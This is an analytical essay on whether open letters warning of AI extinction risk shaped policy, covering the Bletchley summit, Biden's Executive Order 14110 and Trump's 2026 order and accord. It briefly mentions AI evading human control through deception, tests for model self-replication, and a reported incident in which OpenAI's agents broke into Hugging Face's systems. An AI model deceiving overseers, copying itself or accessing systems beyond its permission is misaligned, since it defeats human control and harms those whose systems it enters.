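Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, attributes much more influence to the statements, but means this as criticism. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives used distant dangers to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other current harms that the law was about to address. As evidence, he notes that documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 didn't list societal collapse among AI's risks, but von der Leyen was quoting the CAIS statement by September 2023.

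He is right that something changed. It would have been surprising to hear the president of the European Commission warn of extinction from AI in 2021. But two documents from before the letters and one speech from after them are a small sample, and the release of ChatGPT in between could also explain the change.

American officials knew about the idea of AI causing human extinction almost seven years before the CAIS statement. In October 2016, the White House published a report on the future of AI that described a scenario in which superintelligent machines could leave humans "extinct at worst". The report advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. In 2023, leaders began to take the idea more seriously in public.

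Kayser-Bril also writes that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary rules "a few seconds" after quoting the statement. In the published text, the praise comes more than 350 words after the quotation. In between, she asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, which sets binding rules on the kinds of harm that he says the executives wanted politicians to forget. He adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. If she did, the criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction was the reason.

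His account of the executives' motives has a similar problem. He describes the CAIS statement as a letter published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but a nonprofit published it, and many of the other signatories were academics with no AI company to protect. The best-documented response to the pause letter was a promise of additional rules for the companies' most powerful models, so if the executives who signed it hoped to avoid regulation, the early response went against them.

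The opposite view, that officials cite whatever suits their existing plans, fits most of the evidence from 2023. Von der Leyen had promised a law in 2019, Guterres had been speaking about AI since 2017, the standards organisations wanted more people to write standards, and Blumenthal already had proposals from his May hearing.

But a statement can affect an existing plan. If quoting the statement helps a minister pass a law a year earlier, or keep a clause that companies wanted removed, the statement has changed policy even though the law was someone else's idea. This could happen even if officials only cite what suits them. The rules for foundation models would be a good place to look, because companies had an interest in weakening them and the members who defended them had publicly cited the pause letter. A researcher would have to ask those members whether the letter ever helped them in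 negotiations.

### Bills and briefings in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence that the Superintelligence Statement and *Pacing the Frontier* influenced legislators is that legislators' proposals resemble them. The closest match is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which shares the Superintelligence Statement's central demand. Sanders had very likely heard of that statement, because he appeared at a forum in September 2026 with Steve Bannon, who had signed it.

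The bill's details would be better evidence than its subject. If the bill would end a ban only once the statement's two conditions, scientific agreement and public support, were met, its drafters probably borrowed from the statement. A ban without those conditions would be weaker evidence, since Sanders could have got the idea from many other people warning about AI that year. A citation in the bill's findings, the opening section where American legislators often explain why a law is needed, would show that the drafters used the statement, but they might have written the same bill without it.

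*Pacing the Frontier* is harder to trace because it makes a broader request, for tools to pace AI development. A hearing on how to verify limits on AI training would fit that request, but so would a hearing prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face.

In September 2026, heads of AI companies briefed the Security Council in person. This makes its members' later references to the statements even harder to interpret. A diplomat who mentioned warnings from AI's creators in July 2023 had probably read about a statement or an interview, but one who mentioned them after the briefing could be referring to what the executives said there.

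## Did the statements bring about the 2023 AI Safety Summit?

The statements probably did not bring about the summit on their own. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it on 7 June 2023, eight days after the CAIS statement, and his government mentioned the experts' warning in the announcement. But he had already discussed "existential threats" with the heads of three AI companies on 24 May, and on 27 May a newspaper reported that his MPs were pressing him to host an annual summit on AI. The CAIS statement more likely gave him a good public argument for a plan that was already taking shape, and it may have hurried him.

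### British policy before the CAIS statement

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Ministers publish a white paper on AI regulation, and the pause letter reaches the press |
| April | Ministers announce £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 19–21 May | G7 leaders call for "guardrails" on AI |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 26 May | Sunak meets Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai |
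| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the CAIS statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the CAIS statement in a speech |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The pause letter can't have influenced the white paper, which came out the same day. As Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), ministers wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and thought it "premature" to act on foundation models. They mentioned existential risk only briefly, as a high-impact, low-probability danger.

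The taskforce was mainly meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in large AI models and to encourage their use, though ministers also talked about setting a global standard for safety. So a month after the pause letter, the government was still mostly trying to expand AI in Britain.

The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in Parliament during a debate on data protection, arguing that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. He was asking for tougher rules rather than a summit. Twelve members of the European Parliament had asked for a summit in their reply to the letter, but the British announcement in June mentions neither them nor the letter.

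The idea of a British summit was also years older than any of the statements. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI. The committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence, so it was possible to support a British summit without fearing extinction.

### Had Sunak decided before 30 May?

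If the CAIS statement caused the summit, the record should show no plan for one before 30 May and a change of course in the eight days afterwards.

Evidence from before 30 May complicates the claim that the statements brought about the summit. On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". In it, Sunak described the UK as "well placed to lead the international discussion" about guardrails. The text shows both concern about existential threats and a British ambition to lead six days before 30 May, though it doesn't mention a summit.

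Three days later, the Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) reported that Sunak thought the March white paper was already out of date, and that his MPs wanted him to host an annual international summit to put Britain at the forefront of policing AI. This doesn't mean that he had agreed, but people around him were discussing a summit before the public had heard of the CAIS statement.

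According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two unnamed people with knowledge of Sunak's meeting with the three CEOs said that he asked the CEOs why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit. This is puzzling because the Center for AI Safety didn't publish the statement until six days after the meeting.

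The sources may have misremembered, and merged the meeting with something Sunak said the following week. In that case the invitation may also belong to a later conversation, and the account is weak evidence of when he decided. Sunak may instead have heard about the statement before it came out. This is plausible, because the CEOs must have signed it before 30 May and could have mentioned it to his officials. If so, comparing dates is a weaker test than it seems, because the statement could have influenced a decision he made before its publication.

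The UK government announced the summit eight days after the CAIS statement, which is long enough to decide on a summit but not to plan one. The announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contained very little planning, giving the date as "this autumn" and naming no venue. Bletchley Park (2023) confirmed the place and the November dates on 24 August. This is consistent with a quick decision after the CAIS statement. It is equally consistent with a loose idea from earlier in May that Sunak announced on 7 June because he was meeting President Biden that day and wanted something to present. The announcement also includes supporting quotes from five company executives, which someone had to request and clear, so a decision made after the statement would have taken rather less than eight days.

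Sunak's change of position on AI was probably less sudden than some commentators suggested. Verdict (2023) expected him to "complete his U-turn" in Washington, which implies that he had already begun it. Sanchez Graells (2023), by contrast, wrote on the day of the announcement that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. In October, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as having been "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit, and pointed to the CAIS statement.

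The government's position on regulation hardly changed. The day after the CAIS statement, Hayward (2023) called the government "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, and in October Sunak still said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". A summit was attractive partly because it let him respond to the warnings without passing a law.

The CAIS statement probably did not give Sunak the idea of a summit, or the idea that AI might be an existential threat. But he may well have been undecided about a summit at the end of May and been persuaded by a day of alarming headlines.

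### A reason to give in public

If the CAIS statement instead served mainly to justify the plan, the parts of the plan should predate the statement's release on 30 May, and officials should cite it once they start explaining the plan to the public.

That is roughly what happened. The joint statement of 24 May lists existential threats last in a short list, and only a prime minister and three executives vouch for them. In the June announcement, the UK government wrote near the top that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity, and mentioned the G7 and the meeting with the CEOs several paragraphs later. TIME reports that on 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about "the most extreme risks of all".

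He understandably preferred the experts, because a prime minister who says that three company heads alarmed him in private sounds as if they lobbied him. Hundreds of signatories, many of them academics, are a much more credible source for the same worry.

In October, Sunak said that some experts thought the danger would never arise, but that leaders had to take it seriously and act when so many of the technology's biggest developers were warning about it. The CAIS statement was convenient evidence of those warnings because the developers' names were on it.

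The remaining possibility is that the CAIS statement made no difference. If so, officials should have been able to explain the summit without mentioning the statement, and its wording should not appear in what they produced. One senior official did explain the summit without mentioning it, and the summit's declaration uses none of its distinctive words. But the government used the statement's warning in its announcement, and Sunak read the whole one-sentence statement aloud in a speech a week before the summit, so at least that speech would have been different without it.

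It is harder to show that he would have done anything differently without the statement. He could have made the same case by quoting Altman's testimony to the US Senate or Geoffrey Hinton's interviews after leaving Google, both of which came before 30 May.

Government emails and drafts from 24 May to 7 June would probably show whether the published statement caused the summit. It didn't if a draft from 29 May already includes the summit, but it probably did if officials first proposed the summit on 1 June and attached the newspaper coverage. British government files normally become public after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s to see them.

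### Who persuaded Sunak?

Nearly everyone who has described the decision had some reason to tilt the story.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was Sunak's representative for the summit. A week after it, he told MPs that Sunak had acted because of the state of the technology, according to the transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. Nobody, including the companies, could predict what those models would be able to do. Clifford didn't mention the CAIS statement in his answer.

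Clifford was well placed to know, but he was also defending the summit to a parliamentary committee, where a decision based on investment trends sounds more sober than one based on an open letter. He stressed that this was "not a doom and gloom story". He said Sunak decided "in the summer", which fits June better than May, though people often refer to seasons loosely.

In June 2023, Clifford spoke at a London conference of effective altruists, whose movement includes many people worried about extinction from AI. He encouraged them to join the government but warned that hyping apocalyptic risks was not usually an effective strategy with policymakers. If he was right, the word "extinction" may have done more to win the CAIS statement newspaper coverage than to persuade Downing Street.

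Ian Hogarth, another investor, had signed the pause letter and written the Financial Times essay on "God-like AI". Sunak put him in charge of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June, after announcing the summit, so the appointment resulted from the change in policy rather than causing it. The essay came out in April and could have influenced ministers before then. Hogarth cited the CAIS statement when he appealed to AI researchers to join the taskforce, and praised Sunak for having "stepped up". He was recruiting staff and thanking the man who had just appointed him, so this is poor evidence about why Sunak acted. It is better evidence that the statement later helped with recruitment, because researchers who saw their colleagues' names on it could take a government job on extreme risks without feeling odd.

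The companies have a stronger claim to credit for the summit than either man. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on later press reporting, write that the three CEOs argued in May that Britain could lead an international summit. The CEOs stood to gain a part in the discussions, a reputation for responsibility, and a voluntary process when others wanted laws. Ritchie and colleagues have an interest too. They wrote their history for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and one of the three co-writers, Markus Anderljung, was publicly arguing in 2023 for regulating the most powerful models. They may be inclined to believe that expert argument moves governments.

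If the CEOs both proposed the summit and signed the CAIS statement, they were a common cause of both. The statement and the summit announcement would then have appeared within days of each other even if Sunak had never read the statement.

Critics of effective altruism credited the movement's think tanks and advisers with pushing existential risk up the British agenda. A government spokesperson disputed this, as did Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who belongs to the movement. He said that such think tanks had been petitioning the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. Critics want to show undue influence and the people they accuse want to play it down, so dates are better evidence than either side's account. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, one of the think tanks, took a paper on regulating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models)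 to Downing Street. The paper came out in July, too late to influence the decision to hold a summit, though it could have influenced the agenda.

The British government also had reasons for the summit that had little to do with fear of AI. Joe White, a British envoy, told ITPro Today that focusing on existential risk kept the summit from duplicating the G7's work. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?*, thought that Sunak was trying to establish Britain as a major player in AI and secure himself a political legacy. The June announcement gives O'Malley's view some support, since much of it is about Palantir's new European headquarters, the size of the British AI industry and the advantages of leaving the EU.

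### From "extinction" to "catastrophic harm"

| Text | Worst outcome mentioned | Pandemics and nuclear war | Action proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS statement, 30 May | "Extinction" | Yes, as other priorities | Make the risk a global priority |
| Announcement, 7 June | AI could "endanger humanity" | Yes, as similar dangers | An international framework |
| Sunak's speech, 26 October | "Extinction", but only in the quotation | Only in the quotation | Test models before writing laws |
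| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No | Shared research, policies that differ by country |

The government's June announcement changed the statement's meaning as well as its wording. It described a call for equal priority as a warning of similar danger. António Guterres made the same change five days later.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered in October, Sunak (2023) quoted the CAIS statement in full and then spent several sentences reassuring people. He said it was not a risk that people needed to be "losing sleep over right now" and that he didn't want to be alarmist. He had already mentioned chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, and had introduced the loss of control over AI as one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases". This doesn't contradict the CAIS statement, whose signatories gave no probability,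 but a listener who had read only the statement would probably have come away less worried.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed, doesn't use the word "extinction". Its strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". That could mean the end of humanity or a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, so a government could sign without believing that extinction was possible. The declaration does mention the worry about losing control, as "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also uses the phrase "pro-innovation", the slogan of the March white paper, which arguably influenced the text more clearly than the CAIS statement did.

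Fortune reported on 19 October that Sunak was pushing for the phrase "catastrophic harm" in the draft, so the British weren't asking for "extinction" by the end, either. Negotiators also toned down smaller points, changing "potentially dangerous" AI capabilities in the draft to "potentially harmful" in the final text.

Campaigners had hoped for much more. *Taking control*, a set of proposals from October 2023, graded the summit's possible outcomes in advance. An "adequate" grade required all attendees to acknowledge that continued development of frontier AI posed an extinction risk, and to agree in principle to limit that development. The Declaration does neither, so the summit failed on that scale. The scale was harsh, since the CAIS signatories hadn't asked for limits themselves. Clifford told MPs that negotiators had to keep the text "relatively high-level", and he considered having China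 at the table at all a huge step.

### What lasted

The most durable British result was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced in his October speech. Its funding and its access to AI models seem to predate the CAIS statement. IET described the institute as an evolution of the taskforce, with Hogarth staying on as chair. The taskforce's £100 million dates from April, and TIME's sources say the three companies agreed at the May meeting to let the government test their models before release.

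In June, the taskforce's purpose changed from getting models into use to checking them for dangers. The CAIS statement may have helped with that change, especially with recruitment, but the UK government had already said on 24 May that the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety".

The institute has expertise but little power over companies. TIME reports that officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and dropped the request when the companies refused. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, some before release, but it couldn't certify any as safe or make a company change one. At Bletchley, ten countries and the European Union agreed with the leading companies to work together on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China wasn't part of the agreement, and companies take part voluntarily.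 The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but Ritchie and colleagues noted a year later that it still hadn't introduced them.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name emphasised crime and national security, and ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved it further from the broad idea of safety that Clifford had described to MPs, which included bias as a risk, but not much further from the CAIS statement, which wasn't about bias either.

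Later summits covered more than safety. The next one, in Seoul in May 2024, dropped "safety" from its title but was still mostly about it. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists a network of safety institutes and company commitments among the summit's results. But the Seoul Declaration put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and China didn't sign it. France hosted an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and both hosts gave much more attention to investment and to spreading the benefits of AI.

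Clifford had counted the promise of further summits as an achievement because they would keep the issue on the international agenda. The later summits did keep AI there, but each host chose its own theme, as Sunak had. If the CAIS statement had convinced governments in general that extinction was a priority, the later hosts should have kept it near the top of their agendas. The record better supports the view that the warning suited Sunak's plans in 2023, although the return of Donald Trump, who had little patience for such warnings, would also have pushed the later agendas away from extinction risk.

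## Did the statements shape American executive action?

The statements probably had only a small influence on American presidents' actions on AI. The White House was already working on AI policy when the pause letter came out. When officials explained why President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, they talked about fake images, cloned voices and a Tom Cruise film. The order required companies to report on their most powerful models, which was similar to one of the pause letter's lesser-known requests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump's own accord with AI companies, in September 2026, came within weeks of new warnings being issued, but it has more to do with that summer's hacking incidents than with the calls to slow down.

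### What was under way before each statement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| January 2023 | The government's standards agency, NIST, publishes a framework for managing AI risks |
| 29 March 2023 | The pause letter reaches the press |
| 30 March 2023 | A reporter asks the White House about the pause letter |
| 4 May 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of AI companies |
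| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the CAIS statement |
| June 2023 | Biden discusses AI with campaign groups in San Francisco |
| 21 July 2023 | AI companies make voluntary safety commitments |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |

The White House responded to the pause letter a day after newspapers reported it. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter. She added that federal AI policy was being coordinated through a "comprehensive process", a phrase she used at least five times. She had nothing to announce and didn't mention a pause.

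The reporter, Peter Doocy, then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless AI development was paused indefinitely. The transcript records laughter. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, Doocy admitted that the claim sounded crazy and asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre said only that the White House had seen the letter and understood its signatories' concerns.

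A process that existed on 30 March can't have been a response to a letter that most people had first heard of only the day before. Press secretaries have an incentive to describe a few meetings as a comprehensive process, so the work may have been less advanced than she implied. But the White House had published the Blueprint before ChatGPT came out, so neither the chatbot nor the letter can explain the administration's interest in bias and civil rights.

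ChatGPT is a better explanation than the pause letter for Harris's May meeting with a group of executives, though the letter may have helped bring the meeting about. Harris told the executives, who included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe. PBS's *White House holds news briefing* reported that Biden dropped in, and that Jean-Pierre said Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT".

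The meeting also makes it harder to credit the CAIS statement with later executive action, because the White House had already had the chance to hear two of the statement's best-known signatories in person.

The voluntary commitments came seven weeks after the CAIS statement, so the statement could have played a part. It could have influenced the companies rather than the government, because an executive who has just called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority can't easily refuse to test his models for dangers. However, Meta also made the commitments, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hadn't signed the statement. The companies also had another reason to agree, since voluntary promises were likely to cost them less than a law.

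### Traces of the pause letter in the order

Executive Order 14110, a 36-page presidential instruction to federal agencies, does not contain the word "extinction" or request a pause. If the statements influenced the order, they most likely influenced its requirement that AI companies report to the government.

Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a category called "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

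- making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software weaknesses for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The last example is the closest the order comes to the fear behind the statements.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some powers over private industry, to make companies report on these models. The companies had to tell the government about any current or planned training, how they protected the trained model from theft, and how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Until NIST wrote detailed guidance, the test results had to cover biological weapons, software weaknesses, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", meaning that a model could copy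 itself to other computers.

Officials can't easily tell in advance whether a model will be good at deception, so the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations), or more than 10²³ if its training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a training run would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. It would take longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

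Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so the threshold was roughly five times higher. The signatories of the pause letter had also set their limit just above GPT-4, but they wanted companies to stop there, while the order let companies continue as long as they reported their work. A company that found its model could copy itself would have had to tell the Commerce Department, but the reporting duty would not have stopped the company from releasing the model.

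The pause letter also listed reforms for governments and companies to work on during the pause. Some resemble parts of the order.

| Request in the pause letter | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing |
| New regulators dedicated to AI | A White House council to coordinate existing agencies |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Reports on large models and large computing clusters |
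| Watermarks to identify AI-generated content | A study, followed by guidance |
| Auditing and certification | Guidelines for testing and auditing, but no certification |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | Nothing |

Tracking is the best match because both texts cover hardware as well as models. It is also a fairly unusual idea, so coincidence is less likely than with something like "more testing".

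Watermarking appears in both the letter and the order, but this overlap doesn't show that the letter influenced the order. Boak and O'Brien (2023) wrote in the Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order* that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritise labelling and watermarking, a reason that had nothing to do with the letter.

The companies are also a more direct source than the letter for the order's parts about losing control. Before releasing GPT-4 in March, OpenAI let outside testers check whether the model could copy itself, and Altman suggested a similar test to the Senate in May. The voluntary commitments in July listed self-replication among the dangers to test for, along with biological risks, hacking and the use of tools. The order's list is nearly the same, and Boak and O'Brien describe the order as building on the commitments.

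It is still reasonable to think the statements helped. In March 2023, reporters laughed when Peter Doocy, a fellow reporter, brought up the end of humanity. Seven months later, the president signed an order with a legal definition that covered AI evading human control. The statements may have made it easier for officials to write about loss of control, as the sponsors had hoped. But the reporters may have been laughing at Doocy's delivery, which press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre remarked on, and the people who drafted the definition may have taken the idea seriously all along.

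### The other 35 pages

The order's reporting requirements for models and computing clusters fit on one page. Most of the rest of the order deals with problems that none of the statements emphasised.

On bias, Biden asked for guidance on discrimination in hiring and tenant screening, and for a report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. On labour, he ordered a study of AI's effects on the job market and guidance reminding employers that they must pay workers for all their hours, even if software monitors those hours. To protect privacy, he told officials to review the personal data that agencies bought from brokers. On fraud, he mostly encouraged independent regulators to use their existing powers.

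Other parts of the order would have sped up AI development. Biden wanted easier visas for foreign AI experts, a national pool of computing resources for researchers, and a programme to train 500 new scientists by 2025. Someone who fully accepted the pause letter's argument would be unlikely to include these measures.

This mixture fits Boak and O'Brien's report that labour and civil rights groups, both important allies of Biden's party, put significant pressure on the White House to address harms already happening. The order's opening section lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. All of these could have been listed even if nobody had published a statement about extinction.

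Even on the generous assumption that the reporting duty would not have existed without the pause letter and the CAIS statement, the two statements would account for only one of the order's 36 pages. That page was arguably the most important one for companies, since *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government rather than to private firms. Page counts are a crude measure, but they limit how much of the order the statements could explain.

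### What persuaded Biden?

Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI. He said the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry, and heard how software could turn three seconds of a person's voice into an entire fake conversation. Biden worried about older people getting a call from a scammer who sounded like a relative. According to Boak and O'Brien, he also believed the government had acted too late on social media, and he didn't want to repeat the mistake.

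One weekend at Camp David, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that "if he hadn't already been concerned," the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about.

Fortune (2023) reported that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which is a stronger claim than Reed made. The film can't have started the process, because it reached American cinemas in July 2023, after the meeting with company heads and more than three months after Jean-Pierre's briefing. It could have made Biden, who was already planning to act, take runaway AI more seriously. Reed's account offers more evidence for the film than for the CAIS statement as the source of any fear Biden had of losing control, because Reed mentions the film but not the statement.

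Boak and O'Brien's other examples are more convincing because they match specific parts of the order. Voice cloning and false images help explain the sections on labelling, and pressure from civil rights groups helps explain the section on discrimination. Nobody quoted in their article connects either open statement to any part of the order.

That silence is only weak evidence that the statements had no influence. Reed worked for Biden and had good reason to present him as curious and personally involved, which a story about the president's dog does better than a story about an open letter. Over several months, Biden also met scientists, technology executives and campaigners, some of whom had probably signed or read one of the statements. Biden presumably didn't write the definition of a dual-use foundation model himself, and the officials who did may have had other influences, which they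 have less reason to discuss with reporters.

A cloned voice is evidence of what AI can do now, which anyone can judge without trusting an expert, while the CAIS statement was evidence of what experts believed. A president who had heard a cloned voice needed experts less to understand the risk of fraud, but he couldn't watch a demonstration of human extinction, so he had to rely on experts, executives or films for that risk.

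### Did anything survive the revocation?

A year after Biden signed the order, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) claimed that agencies had finished every task due by then, more than a hundred of them. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies had already published their reports and guidance, but the revocation removed the legal basis for requiring companies to report on their models.

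The Biden administration had set up a government AI testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, alongside the order. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Britain also kept its institute but dropped "safety" from the name.

The revocation shows that any influence the statements had depended on who was president. They may still have influenced Biden. If the warnings had convinced officials of both parties that powerful models needed monitoring, Trump could have kept the reporting requirement and dropped the sections on equity and bias.

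He returned to part of the idea 16 months later, on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that officials will use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones belong in it. The order, published in the Federal Register, gives the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency and provides for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their models.

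The White House weakened the AI executive order before Trump signed it. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), he postponed an earlier signing amid concerns about overregulation. Earlier drafts set 90 days of government access before a model's release, while the final version encourages companies to give 30 days.

None of this looks like an effect of the statements. The Superintelligence Statement had called for a prohibition seven months earlier, but Trump's order aims to speed up AI innovation as well as improve security. *Pacing the Frontier* and the break-in at Hugging Face both came after the order, so they can't have caused it. It was more likely prompted by AI models becoming good at hacking, which worried national security officials who may have had no interest in extinction risk.

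The June order shows that American officials were already prepared to act on dangerous AI before the letter and the incidents that summer. That makes it harder to credit either with starting what happened in September.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump announced a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of checks that companies should have: internal controls on what their models can do, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee everything. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

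| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Above a classified threshold for cyber capability | The companies' most advanced models |
| What companies do | Report training plans, security and test results | Give the government early access | Set up internal controls and hire outside auditors |
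| Binding on companies? | Yes | No | No |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking |

The accord came 17 days after Dario Amodei's essay and two months after *Pacing the Frontier*, so either could have influenced it. The accord matches the essay more closely. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. The accord includes an outside auditor, and Amodei signed it. But it does not address the pace of development, the main subject of both the essay and the letter.

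The July incidents had a clearer influence on the accord. Its controls should ensure that AI systems don't hack into or access other systems unintentionally. That is fairly precisely what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, and neither slowing AI down nor preventing extinction would require such a specific promise. Some of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may have been reacting to the same break-in, though.

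Mark Zuckerberg, who had signed neither document, reportedly drafted the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation he had the week before at a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg was sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then suggested a set of shared principles to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives before their meeting with Trump. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar account.

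Gold relied on one unnamed source, and NDTV repeated Gold's report, so these articles don't amount to three confirmations. The source could be someone close to Zuckerberg, who would benefit from appearing to have brought the industry together.

Even if the story is accurate, it explains who wrote the accord better than why the companies wanted one. Zuckerberg and Johnson were presumably discussing regulation because the break-in and the September warnings had made new rules more likely. In that case, the warnings contributed to the accord by giving companies a reason to try to avoid those rules. This would be a real effect, but not the one the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted, since they had asked the government to build the means to slow AI down and got a promise that companies would check themselves.

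Zuckerberg's first draft would be the most helpful evidence. If it already included the outside auditor, Amodei's essay or the general mood may have influenced him. If the auditor appeared only after the draft went to Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who had issued the warnings probably added it themselves.

Trump's behaviour is the main reason to doubt that the warnings changed his mind. Hindustan Times reported that he still supported rapid AI development and more data centres, although he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Stan noted that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Microsoft had made the voluntary commitments under Biden in 2023, so by this measure Trump got less from the industry.

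At the meeting, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", saying the technology wasn't "artificial". There is no reason to think he took the term from the Superintelligence Statement, whose signatories had used almost the same word less than a year earlier for a technology they wanted to prohibit. His instruction will greatly increase official use of the term, so counting those uses won't measure the statement's influence.

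### The dialogue with China

The two governments announced their dialogue on 25 September, after Xi's visit. Axios reported that it would include a channel for communicating about AI incidents. No country can safely slow down alone if its rivals won't, and *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for an international effort. The dialogue is closer to that than the accord is.

The timing counts against Amodei's essay as the main cause. He published it 13 days before the announcement, and officials usually spend longer than that negotiating the results of a summit between presidents. The July letter and the break-in both came early enough, but a channel for reporting incidents is a more obvious response to the break-in than to a letter about pacing.

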